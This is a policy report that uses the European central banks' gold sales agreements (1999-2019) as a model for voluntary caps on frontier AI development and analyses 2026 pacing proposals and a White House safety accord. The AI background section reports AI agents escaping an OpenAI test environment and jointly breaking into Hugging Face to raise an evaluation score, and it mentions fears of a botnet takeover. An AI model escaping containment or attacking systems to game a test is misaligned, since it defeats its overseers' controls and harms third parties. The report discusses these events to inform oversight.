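# The Washington Agreement on Gold as a model for voluntary output caps among frontier AI developers, and why it lapsed in 2019

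## Central bank gold in 1999 and the proposal to slow frontier AI in 2026

Fifteen European central banks announced the Washington Agreement on Gold on 26 September 1999, during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Washington. They voluntarily agreed to sell no more than about 400 tonnes of gold a year between them for the next five years. Central banks renewed the arrangement in 2004, 2009 and 2014 and let it lapse in 2019. The four agreements are called the Central Bank Gold Agreements, or the gold agreements in this report. They are an example of an output cap, which is a limit that competitors or co-owners of a resource accept on how much they produce or sell.

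In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies building the most capable AI systems should slow down and coordinate to do so. Such an agreement would also be an output cap, or close to one, and its designers would face some of the problems the central banks faced, such as what to count and whom to include. No published work appears to use the gold agreements as a model for AI. The analogy still needs testing and may fail in places.

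### The gold market before September 1999

Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, so its central bank had to hold gold. Governments later ended this exchange but mostly kept their gold. In September 1999, central banks held about 33,000 tonnes, nearly a quarter of all the gold above ground, according to the World Gold Council's *Central Bank Gold Agreements*. Much of it was in Western Europe and North America.

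Central banks had decent reasons to want less gold. Gold in a vault pays no interest, and its price had fallen from about $850 an ounce in January 1980 to under $300 in the spring of 1999. By then the central banks of the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had all sold gold or announced that they would.

When a central bank sells gold, it adds to the supply from mines and scrap dealers. Lending can also add to supply. A central bank lends bars, for a fee, to a commercial bank that deals in bullion. The borrower sells the bars at today's price and promises to return the same weight later. It might do this for a mining company that wants to fix the price of gold it has not yet mined, and the company's future output then repays the loan. The central bank still has a claim to its gold, but another buyer now owns the bars. Repaying a loan takes gold off the market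 again, so lending adds to supply only when the total on loan grows. Lending was growing in the late 1990s, and the World Gold Council lists it beside outright sales as a source of the extra gold. The 1999 agreement therefore froze lending as well as capping sales.

Britain's sales show why one country's selling worried the others. On 7 May 1999, with gold at $282.40 an ounce, the British government announced that it would auction a large part of its gold reserve. It wanted to diversify its reserves, which Treasury studies had found would make their total value about 20 percent less volatile. Before the British gold reached the market, many traders sold short, borrowing gold and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. By 20 July, two weeks after the first auction, the price was $252.80. Britain sold about 395 tonnes, roughly half its gold, for about $3.5 billion over 17 auctions,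 the last in March 2002.

Some arithmetic puts that sum in proportion. A tonne contains about 32,150 troy ounces, so a fall of nearly $30 an ounce took around $31 billion off the value of the 33,000 tonnes that central banks held. Britain owned about 2 percent of that gold and bore about 2 percent of the loss. The other holders bore the rest and had no say in the decision. Gold had been sliding for years, and the British announcement cannot account for the whole fall, but even a fifth of $31 billion is well above everything that Britain earned from its auctions. (For a central bank with no intention of selling, this was a loss on paper. For one that was planning a sale of its own, it was a loss of real income.)

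Switzerland's plan was more than three times as large. The country had decided that its central bank did not need 1,300 tonnes, about half of its gold, for monetary policy. Those sales had not begun by September 1999, so traders had to guess at their timing and at which country would announce sales next. A holder that expected others to sell had a reason to sell first. According to the World Gold Council, fear about central banks' intentions pushed the price down beyond the effect of their actual sales.

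The fall in the gold price also hurt countries that mine gold, including several of the "heavily indebted poor countries", the group that qualifies for international debt relief. The World Gold Council, which stresses this harm, represents an industry that benefits from high gold prices, but there is little dispute that countries earn less from exporting gold when its price falls. Gold-mining countries therefore also had an interest in limiting central bank sales, though only the central banks were in a position to do so.

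### What a frontier developer does, and where a cap could bite

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training such a model has two main stages.

The first is pretraining. The developer runs a huge amount of text through the model, which predicts each next word or word fragment. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next predictions slightly better. The model picks up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning along the way, but at this point it only continues text.

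The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing software or solving a mathematical problem, and a person, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage does much to turn a text predictor into an agent, a model that operates software and works through a task over many steps. Both stages count towards training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make the model.

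Deployment is what comes afterwards: running the trained model, whether for paying customers or for the developer's own staff.

A cap could apply to training or to deployment. A cap on training slows the arrival of more capable models. A cap on deployment lets developers keep building them but restricts their use, for example by limiting who gets access or how many copies run at once. Training resembles mining gold, and deployment resembles selling it. The central banks limited sales of gold they already held, so the closest literal counterpart to their agreement would be a cap on deployment.

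Most of the argument in 2026 concerns the other half, the making of new models. A practical reason is that a limit on sales to customers would not slow a developer that uses a model internally to build its successor. A limit on deployment would also have to cover internal use, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than a gold auction.

The usual word in this debate is "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more narrowly, as managing when developers in one country, or across the world, build AIs that exceed a stated level of capability. Pacing in this sense governs dates, whereas the gold agreements capped the tonnes sold. The 1999 signatories also didn't have to decide what counted as a tonne, while AI developers would have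 to decide how to define a level of capability.

### Amodei's three steps and the replies

The immediate background to the proposal was a security incident in July 2026, when more than 1,200 AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The figure comes from a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No customer was using them, so a cap on commercial deployment would not have applied to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and he told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

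In the same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask their employers to slow down at once. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not yet exist.

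Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. In it, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other is the Hugging Face incident. He concedes that it injured nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally badly aligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast by the head of one company, and the incident supports only part of it. The incident showed that agents will coordinate to attack systems nobody told them to attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon they could do so on that scale.

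When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks current models are good material for that research, and that even an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Under the pacing he describes, training would continue, but companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

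The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this is legally difficult, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, and Amodei says it will need government support.
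3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps could include an output cap. The first lets outsiders see what a company is doing but does not slow the company down.

Three rivals replied within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, formerly xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and "the details need working through".

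These replies express agreement on direction but contain very little that anyone could later hold a company to. Altman went furthest, promising outside evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI, as 凤凰网 reported, which matches Anthropic's commitment under the first step. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. In the replies Berkowitz quotes, neither Musk nor Hassabis promised any specific action, and none of the three named a quantity or a date.

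David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules that suit them. It is reasonable to suspect this of any output cap, since those who join one usually hope to gain by it. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. But the dare does not address the problem the 1,386 employees had described, that a company slowing down alone may lose ground to the rest.

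Sacks and others also objected that China would catch up. Amodei accepts a version of this. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that the lead of US companies over authoritarian regimes will limit pacing within democracies, because if they slow down by more than that lead, unpaced Chinese projects will pull ahead. By his account, a cap among companies in democratic countries can gain no more time than the length of their lead.

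### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after the essay, Trump and six American companies signed a safety accord that several of the same executives had reason to welcome. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. Nvidia is included mainly as a supplier, since it makes the chips on which much of the industry trains its models.

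Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
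3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they report.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety.

The accord does not limit output, so a company could satisfy all four layers while training larger models faster and releasing them to more people than before. It addresses how carefully developers work, whereas the central banks in 1999 agreed to limit how much gold they sold. The third layer overlaps with Amodei's first step, but an auditor could assess a set of controls without anything like an employee's continuing access. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers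 should too* (2026) also pointed out that the accord names no auditors.

The accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), and the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The gold agreements were voluntary too, so this alone does not distinguish the accord from them.

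Two signatories presented the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it was not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Amodei called it "a start". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets Sacks, who was advising the president but had not signed, as treating the job as done. The accord's text is compatible with both views, because it says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

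Amodei has since moved further in that direction. He published a second essay in the autumn, and its proposed principles for AI legislation include a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A speed limit would restrict progress itself, which the accord does not do, but Amodei proposes it as a matter for legislators.

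## What the four gold agreements required and whether they restrained sales

The Washington Agreement takes about a minute to read. Fifteen institutions signed it: the European Central Bank (ECB), the national central banks of the eleven countries that then used the euro, and the central banks of Britain, Sweden and Switzerland. The World Gold Council's *After the Gold Standard, 1931-1999* contains the whole text. In its five clauses, the signatories stated that:

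1. "Gold will remain an important element of global monetary reserves."
2. They would not enter the market as sellers, except to carry out sales they had already decided on.
3. They would spread those already decided sales over five years in a "concerted programme", selling no more than "approximately 400 tonnes" a year and 2,000 tonnes in all.
4. They would not expand their gold lending, or their use of gold futures and options, over the same period.
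5. They would review the agreement after five years.

The second clause is stricter than a ceiling, because a central bank with no plan to sell on 26 September 1999 could not start selling until 2004, however much room remained under the 400 tonnes. The exemption for sales already decided let the banks whose plans had worried the market go ahead. Switzerland's 1,300 tonnes and the 365 that Britain planned to sell came to 83 percent of the five-year ceiling. Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands also had plans but had not declared the amounts. The statement does not list the sales already decided, so an outsider would have struggled to show that any particular sale fell outside the exemption.

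"Approximately" applies only to the annual figure. A bank could finish a sale a few weeks early without putting the group in breach, but any sales above the 2,000-tonne total would break the agreement.

The fourth clause closed off other ways of adding to supply. A gold future is a contract to deliver gold at a fixed price on a later date, and an option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell at a fixed price. A central bank can use either to put pressure on the price without moving any gold. Lending mattered more. According to the World Gold Council, the signatories later stated that they had 2,119.32 tonnes out on lease in September 1999, which was more than they were allowing themselves to sell in five years. Increasing that lending by only a fifth would have added as much gold to the market as a full year of permitted sales.

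Several large gold holders supported the agreement without signing it. The United States and Japan indicated that they would follow its guidelines. Australia, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank that serves central banks, either associated themselves with it informally or said at other times that they would not sell. The signatories held 47.6 percent of official gold, according to figures in the BIS's *70th Annual Report* (2000). Together with these five holders, they held about 84 percent.

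### How the terms loosened

At the first renewal, the signatories dropped their promise not to enter the market as sellers. The first agreement had allowed only sales already decided, under a lower ceiling. The ECB's *Joint Statement on Gold* (2004) covers sales "already decided and to be decided", so a central bank could now plan new sales and carry them out at once, provided the group sold no more than 500 tonnes a year and 2,500 tonnes over five years. The signatories also removed the word "approximately" from the limit. They kept the limit on lending and derivatives, still based on the totals of September 1999.

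The ECB's *Joint Statement on Gold* (2009) returned the ceiling to 400 tonnes a year and 2,000 in all, and omitted the clause on lending, which central banks were doing very little of by then. The signatories also noted that the IMF intended to sell 403 tonnes and that these sales would fit within the ceilings, in effect offering part of their allowance to an institution that had not signed. Other central banks bought more than half of the IMF's gold directly, including 200 tonnes that went to India, so that part never reached the market.

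The fourth agreement set no numerical cap on sales. In the joint statement from the ECB (2014), the signatories agreed to keep coordinating their gold transactions to avoid disturbing the market, and said they had no current plans to sell significant amounts. Because they did not promise to refrain from selling, a signatory could have changed its mind the next month and sold any amount without breaching the agreement, as long as it coordinated with the others.

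| | 1999 | 2004 | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual ceiling | About 400 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 400 tonnes | None |
| Five-year ceiling | 2,000 tonnes | 2,500 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes | None |
| Sales allowed | Already decided sales only | Old and new plans | Old and new plans | Any, if coordinated |
| Lending and derivatives | No expansion | No more than in September 1999 | No clause | No separate clause |
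| Signatories at the start | 15 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| Changes in membership | | Britain left and Greece joined; Slovenia (2006), Cyprus and Malta (2008) and Slovakia (2009) followed | Estonia joined in 2011 | Latvia was on the list; 22 signatories by 2019 |

Apart from Britain's departure, membership changed as countries adopted the euro. Harvey (2009) records that Slovenia, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia each joined at about the time they adopted the currency, and Central Banking's *Estonia joins third central bank gold agreement* reports the same of Estonia. The new members held little gold. In 2009 Slovenia had 3.2 tonnes and Malta half a tonne, while Germany had more than 3,400.

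### What the signatories sold

The next table compares sales with the ceiling, in years that run from 27 September to 26 September. The figures for the first agreement come from Harvey, those for the second from Reuters' *European cenbanks sell 144 t of gold in 5th year* (2009), and those for 2009 to 2011 from the World Gold Council's *European central banks halt gold sales* (2011). Nearly all originate with the World Gold Council, an industry body. The figure for 2006–07 matches the official 475.75 tonnes in the ECB's *Information on gold sales during the third year* (2007).

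| Year | Ceiling (tonnes) | Sales (tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | about 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 2000–01 | about 400 | 404 | +4 |
| 2001–02 | about 400 | 393 | −7 |
| 2002–03 | about 400 | 418 | +18 |
| 2003–04 | about 400 | 385 | −15 |
| 2004–05 | 500 | 497.2 | −2.8 |
| 2005–06 | 500 | 395.8 | −104.2 |
| 2006–07 | 500 | 475.8 | −24.2 |
| 2007–08 | 500 | 358 | −142 |
| 2008–09 (to late August) | 500 | 144 | −356 |
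| 2009–10 | 400 | 7.1 | −392.9 |
| 2010–11 | 400 | 1.1 | −398.9 |
| 2011–14 (three years) | 1,200 | under 17 | more than −1,183 |
| 2014–19 | none | no significant amounts | |

The signatories sold more than 400 tonnes in two of the first five years. The larger excess, in 2002–03, was 4.5 percent, which the word "approximately" in the limit can reasonably cover. They sold less the following year, and their sales over the five years came to exactly 2,000 tonnes.

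The signatories' counted sales for 2004–05 were 497.2 tonnes, just under the ceiling. That total excluded about 17 tonnes that France transferred to the BIS in late 2004 as part of a purchase of BIS shares, a transaction that Reuters notes was outside the scope of the agreement. Including it would have raised the year's total to about 514 tonnes, above the ceiling. The exclusion was reasonable, since gold that passes from one official institution to another does not reach private buyers.

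After that the ceiling mattered less and less. In January 2006 Alan Williamson, an analyst at HSBC, counted 1,441 tonnes of confirmed and probable sales for the entire second agreement and concluded that the signatories were highly unlikely to sell the full 2,500 tonnes allowed, according to Central Banking's *Report says CB gold sales won't meet quota*. He was right about the shortfall, but sales exceeded his count, reaching about 1,871 tonnes, three quarters of the ceiling, by late August 2009.

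The signatories almost stopped selling gold under the third agreement. The World Gold Council's *Central Bank Gold Agreement renewal demonstrates continued commitment to transparency* (May 2014) reported that they had sold less than 25 tonnes, mostly to mint coins, against a limit of 2,000. According to the ECB (2019), they had made no significant sales for nearly a decade by the time the last agreement ended.

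### Whether the ceiling changed what they sold

On this record the signatories kept their word for twenty years, but that does not show that the agreements restrained them. Some scholars had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties, and had concluded that enforcement matters little and that breaches tend to come from unclear wording or a lack of means. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states may comply because their treaties require so little of them. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. In a deep agreement, each party gives up something it wants, so it has more to gain by cheating, and the others need a stronger threat of punishment to deter it. One would therefore expect good compliance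 without any punishment when an agreement is shallow.

The signatories of the third gold agreement used about 1 percent of their allowance, so even a ceiling a tenth as high would not have restrained their sales. AI developers would comply just as fully with a cap on training compute if it were set above what every developer already planned to use. Anyone judging such a cap would need to know those plans, because compliance figures alone would not show whether it had restrained anyone.

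The 1999 agreement is harder to assess. The ceiling was clearly built around existing plans. Philip Klapwijk of GFMS, a precious metals research firm, wrote during the first agreement that one of its purposes was to provide a framework for the Swiss and British sales and other intended disposals. His article in the London Bullion Market Association's journal, *Official Gold Sales and the Central Bank Gold Agreement*, also estimated that official sales worldwide were running about 200 tonnes a year above their 1989 to 1998 average. The signatories sold 1,615 tonnes in the agreement's first four years, while all central banks together had sold 1,463 tonnes in the previous four, according to *Some capital news Washington Agreement* in The Northern Miner, a Canadian mining newspaper. By those figures, worldwide official sales rose by at least a tenth under the cap.

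The agreement therefore did not reduce sales below their earlier level, though there are some signs that sales would have risen further without it.

After four years the signatories had 385 tonnes left under the five-year ceiling, and in the fifth year they sold 385 tonnes, which is hard to explain if nobody was tracking the total. Some planned sales also fell outside the period. *Banks renew Washington agreement* (The Northern Miner, 2004) reports that the Swiss central bank expected to have sold 1,170 of its 1,300 tonnes by September 2004, leaving 130 for the next agreement, and that the Dutch had arranged to sell a further 65 tonnes after that date. The ceiling may have delayed these 195 tonnes of sales, but it did not prevent them. The Swiss programme began only in 2000 and might have taken that long anyway.

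Countries that had no sales plans in 1999 provide stronger evidence of restraint. Six nations made all the sales under the first agreement, led by Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands and Portugal (BullionVault, 2016). Others began selling as soon as the agreement's second clause, which banned new sales plans, expired in 2004, as one would expect if the clause had been holding them back. France sold 115 tonnes in the first year and about 562 tonnes by mid-2009, more than any other signatory. The ECB sold about 272 tonnes over the same period and Spain about 242.

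The French may also have simply changed their minds. Klapwijk had written that a French decision to sell would be "an extraordinary development", because France had long been the most vocal supporter of gold among the large holders. He expected Germany to be the main seller under a second agreement. Germany asked for a quota of 600 tonnes but sold about 25. The higher ceiling of 2004 therefore made room for German sales that mostly did not happen, while France supplied much of the gold that was sold. Since forecasts made one year ahead were so wrong, nobody can say with much confidence what France would have done in 2001 without the agreement.

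The agreement also removed the incentive to sell before other countries did. Klapwijk reports that in 1999 other countries did "a good deal" of selling ahead of the British auctions and the expected Swiss sales. Seen this way, the 2,000 tonnes should be compared with what the signatories would have sold in a race, which could have been much more than their published plans. The first agreement probably did restrain some central banks, mainly by keeping new sellers out and slowing existing ones. The second may have done so in its first year. There is no evidence that the ceiling held anyone back after about 2007, and by then it was well above actual sales.

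### The price jump and what caused it

If the amount sold hardly fell, something else must explain the large price movement. Gold had fallen from about $291 an ounce in January 1999 to a low of $254 in late August. The announcement came as a major surprise to traders. The price then rose from about $260 to more than $330 in early October, according to the BIS, before losing part of the gain in a very volatile market.

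A sale of 100 tonnes equalled only about 4 percent of a year's mine production and about a tenth of one day's trading in London, by the BIS's estimate. The permitted 400 tonnes a year was small compared with the market, but official reserves as a whole equalled 13 years of production. The BIS suggested that traders treated each sale as a signal of how much of this stock might follow. An agreement that merely confirmed existing plans could therefore still move the price a long way, because traders learned from it that almost no other official gold would be sold for five years.

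The BIS tested the effect of such news with an event study, which compares prices just before and after a set of announcements. Its economists identified every day between January 1998 and March 2000 when news about official gold sales reached the market. They sorted the news into 26 negative events, such as reports of sales, and 12 positive ones, such as a decision to abandon a sale, and averaged the change in the London gold price around the events in each group.

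Bad news lowered the gold price by no more than 0.25 percent on average, and the price recovered almost fully within days. Good news raised the price, also only briefly, but this result depended mainly on the September 1999 agreement. Without that event, the price fell slightly on average after good news.

The sample is small, and sorting the news required judgement, since news of a completed sale can reassure traders as easily as alarm them. Still, the study makes it unlikely that the market reacted strongly to every report about central bank gold. The BIS's explanation was that most of the news concerned completed sales. The Washington Agreement covered future sales, which could explain why it stood out.

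Later announcements had much less effect. When the signatories raised their annual ceiling by 100 tonnes in 2004, "the gold market yawned", wrote The Northern Miner, which thought the same news would have sent the market into a tailspin in 1999. The ECB's *The Last Central Bank Gold Agreement* (2019) describes the price effect of every announcement after the first as negligible, including the news that the agreement would end. The first was "a novelty and a surprise". This is a signatory's brief assessment, without published estimates to support it, but it agrees with what others observed. The LBMA's *The European Central Bank Gold Agreement Part 3* (2009) recorded that some in the trade were by then openly asking how relevant the arrangement still was.

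Some of the jump in 1999 had little to do with central bank sales. Mining companies had increased their forward sales by more than 400 percent in the first three quarters of that year. These are fixed-price contracts that lead banks to borrow gold and sell it at once. The BIS calculated that the increase was equal to about 10 percent of the annual gold supply, and it held the miners partly responsible for the falling price. Investment funds were also selling short. Both groups were betting on a further fall or protecting themselves against one. Klapwijk credited the agreement with making funds cut their short selling and eventually buy, and with making miners start to reduce their forward positions. He believed that gold would otherwise probably have dropped below $250. He described the market as "ready for such a shift", which suggests that the same announcement might have had less effect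 a year or two earlier.

The freeze on lending would have reinforced this, because short sellers have to borrow gold. LeCompte, in *Central Bank Gold Reserves/Lending and Gold Price*, summarises a study by the economist Dirk Baur that uses monthly data on reserves and prices from 1968 to 2015, and on gold borrowing fees from 1989. Baur used quantile regression, which estimates how one variable relates to the low, middle and high values of another, and not only to its average. He found that the market could absorb central bank sales without affecting the price, whereas central bank purchases pushed it up. In his view, central banks can put a floor under the gold price but cannot hold it down. He also argued that borrowing and short selling helped keep the price flat in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the unwinding of those positions contributed to its rise in the 2000s.

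If Baur is right, limiting the tonnes sold did less to support the price than limiting lending and changing expectations. The evidence for this is not strong. LeCompte calls the statistical findings generally weak, and the relationship between gold reserves and the gold price changes direction between periods. It was positive from 1996 to 2000, for example, and negative from 2002 to 2008, when the price rose while central banks reduced their gold.

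The agreement's effect on volatility is also less clear than its signatories suggested. In remarks reposted by Another Freegold Blog (2011), a speaker from the Banque de France said that the agreement had reduced uncertainty and overall volatility, but conceded that the first reaction was "extreme". The BIS also saw calmer conditions by early 2000. But on 7 February 2000 gold jumped by about $20 within hours after a single large mining company changed its hedging strategy. The agreement had reassured traders about central banks, but it could not prevent sudden price movements that had other causes.

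### The miners that had sold forward

Higher prices nearly bankrupted Ashanti Goldfields, one of Africa's largest gold producers, although they were supposed to help such companies. The Ghanaian company, 20 percent owned by the government, had protected itself against falling prices with a net forward position of about 10 million ounces. On a position of that size, each $10 rise in the gold price adds roughly $100 million to the paper loss. The company's contracts went from a gain of $290 million in mid-1999 to a loss of $570 million in early October, according to Hirschler's *Ashanti reports loss after tumultuous year*.

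Ashanti also owned unmined gold that it had not sold forward, and this became more valuable as the price rose. Its difficulty was finding cash for margin calls, the immediate payments its banks could demand as security against the loss on the contracts. The gold that would settle those contracts was still in the ground. GhanaWeb's *ASHANTI GOLDFIELDS Wrong footed*, a comment from that October, called it ironic that the central banks had squeezed one of the developing-country producers they had been trying to help.

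Ashanti survived by making a deal with its creditors. Fifteen counterparties agreed to make no margin calls for three years in return for warrants convertible into about 15 percent of its shares, The Independent's *Ashanti tries to shake off cash crisis with hedge-fund deal* reported. Ashanti also sold half of its Geita project in Tanzania, according to The Northern Miner. The mining company Lonmin cut its bid for Ashanti from the equivalent of $7.50 a share to about $5.95, The Northern Miner's *Hedge books worry Ashanti, Cambior* reported.

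The agreement was not responsible for all of Ashanti's $183.9 million loss in 1999. The largest item in the accounts was a $171.1 million write-down at its Obuasi mine, where it was ending surface mining. The company had also chosen to take on a position far larger than its cash could support. Cambior, a Canadian miner, faced margin calls on its own contracts and had to sell assets too.

Most miners that used such contracts did not come close to collapse, though they benefited less. *An event study approach to shocks in gold prices* (Wynne, Kim and Nam, 2009) compared the share returns of 36 gold mining companies that used gold derivatives with those of 22 that did not. It measured returns over the three days around the British announcement of May 1999 and the central banks' announcement that September, after allowing for movements in the stock market and the gold price. Companies with derivatives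 lost less in May, because the contracts insured them against a fall in the gold price, but they also gained less in September, when the price rose.

The central banks' secrecy allowed the agreement to surprise the market, and that surprise was much of the reason the market turned. The secrecy also gave companies like Ashanti no chance to reduce their positions first. Designers of a cap on AI deployment would similarly have to decide how much notice to give, since a company that had promised customers AI services at a fixed price could face much the same problem if the cap made those services more expensive to supply.

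## Why the signatories let the gold agreement lapse in 2019

On 26 July 2019 the ECB and the 21 other signatories announced that they would not renew the fourth gold agreement when it expired that September. In the ECB's *As market matures central banks conclude...* (2019), they gave four reasons:

- The gold market had developed considerably since 1999 in "maturity, liquidity and investor base".
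- The gold price had risen about fivefold.
- The signatories had not sold significant amounts of gold for nearly a decade.
- Central banks and other official institutions had become net buyers, meaning that together they bought more gold than they sold.

All four statements are accurate, but the price rise is the weakest reason for ending a limit on sales, since a central bank that wants to sell gold would rather sell at $1,400 an ounce than at $260.

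The ECB explained the first reason in a longer analysis later that year, concluding that the market had become better at absorbing large transactions, which reduced the need for an agreement. In 1999 most of the demand for gold came from jewellery, and central banks were adding to supply. Exchange-traded products, which let people invest in gold without storing it, then brought in pension funds and small investors. By the end of 2018 these products held about 2,300 tonnes, nearly six times what the first agreement had allowed its signatories to sell in a year. Trading in gold futures in New York had multiplied, and so had the dollar value of gold transfers in London, though some of the London increase only reflects the higher gold price.

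That is probably true, but the market was already large compared with the permitted sales in 1999. Traders feared that the much larger stock of official gold might be sold too, and this stock had not shrunk. At the end of 2018 it was still around 33,200 tonnes, according to the World Gold Council. But traders no longer expected central banks to sell it, which makes the third and fourth reasons much more important than the first two.

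The market's reaction supports this. The gold price had jumped in 1999, but when the signatories announced the end of the agreement, it "barely budged", as Canepa and Hobson reported in *Europe's central banks ditch 20-year-old gold sales agreement*. The following Monday it was up 0.1 percent at $1,420, according to Whitehouse's *Gold Holds Steady ahead of Key Risks Events*. An analyst she quotes thought the news was slightly good for the price, because it showed that central banks considered the market healthy enough to function without them.

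### Why the central banks stopped wanting to sell

The World Gold Council welcomed the decision and credited the agreement with helping to stabilise the gold price. But the agreement was meant to manage sales, and sales stopped mostly for unrelated reasons, so its success explains little of why it ended.

The World Gold Council's *In response to the ECB's announcement...* (2019) explains why European central banks had wanted to sell. They had inherited large stocks of gold from the gold standard and from Bretton Woods, the post-war system of fixed exchange rates, and no longer saw a need for so much once exchange rates floated. By 2019 many government bonds had negative yields, so an investor who held one to maturity was certain to lose money, and paying no interest was no longer much of a disadvantage for gold. The ECB adds that gold carries no risk of default and that its price tends to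 move independently of other assets, which matters more to a central bank after a financial crisis than before one.

The World Gold Council dates the change to the 2008 financial crisis. In its 2011 announcement of that year's figures, Natalie Dempster, one of its directors, said that European central banks' appetite for sales had "dissipated since the onset of the financial crisis". The timing fits imperfectly, because the signatories had already sold much less than the ceiling allowed in 2005–06, before the crisis, and again in the year to September 2008, most of which came before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Some of them had finished the sales they had planned. The crisis better explains why sales then almost stopped within two years and no new sellers came forward.

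The agreement may still have helped in two ways. It removed one motive for selling, the fear that others would sell first. It also slowed sales, so some central banks may have reached 2008 with gold they would otherwise have sold at $300 an ounce, and by then they had good reasons to keep it. Nobody can say how many tonnes this was, but a cap can be useful without solving the underlying problem if circumstances happen to change while it is in force.

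The signatories had already dropped the cap in 2014, and the market reacted calmly then too. Gold briefly rose above $1,300 an ounce on the day of the announcement, according to *European central banks recommit to gold, price won't budge*. In 2019 the signatories repeated two statements from the ECB's 2014 announcement almost word for word, that gold remained an important element of reserves and that they had no plans to sell significant amounts. They gave up only the coordination and the five-year review.

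Canepa and Hobson date the last significant sales to 2011, three years before the signatories removed the ceiling, but the World Gold Council's figures indicate that the signatories had all but stopped selling in 2009. Of the 53.3 tonnes sold under the agreement in the year to September 2011, 52.2 came from the IMF, which had not signed. From 2009 the signatories kept a numerical ceiling for five years with hardly any sales to limit, then continued the formal agreement without a ceiling for another five.

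### Whether they wanted more freedom

Ronan Manly, an analyst at the bullion dealer BullionStar, argued instead in *Europe's Central Banks Look Ready to Buy Gold* that the central banks wanted to be free to buy gold. He suspected that the signatories had secretly agreed not to buy any, perhaps in an unpublished annex, and were now abandoning that commitment, so that it would soon be "open season" for buying. He also believed that the gold agreements had been a cover for gold that the central banks had already sold or leased in the 1990s.

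Manly had some circumstantial evidence. The signatories had bought almost no gold for twenty years while Russia, China and India bought a great deal, and in the 1970s the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had openly agreed with Switzerland not to increase their total gold stock. But he produced no document from the period of the gold agreements, and the signatories had a simpler reason not to buy. In 2019, gold already made up 72 percent of Germany's reserves and 61 percent of France's, compared with less than 3 percent of China's.

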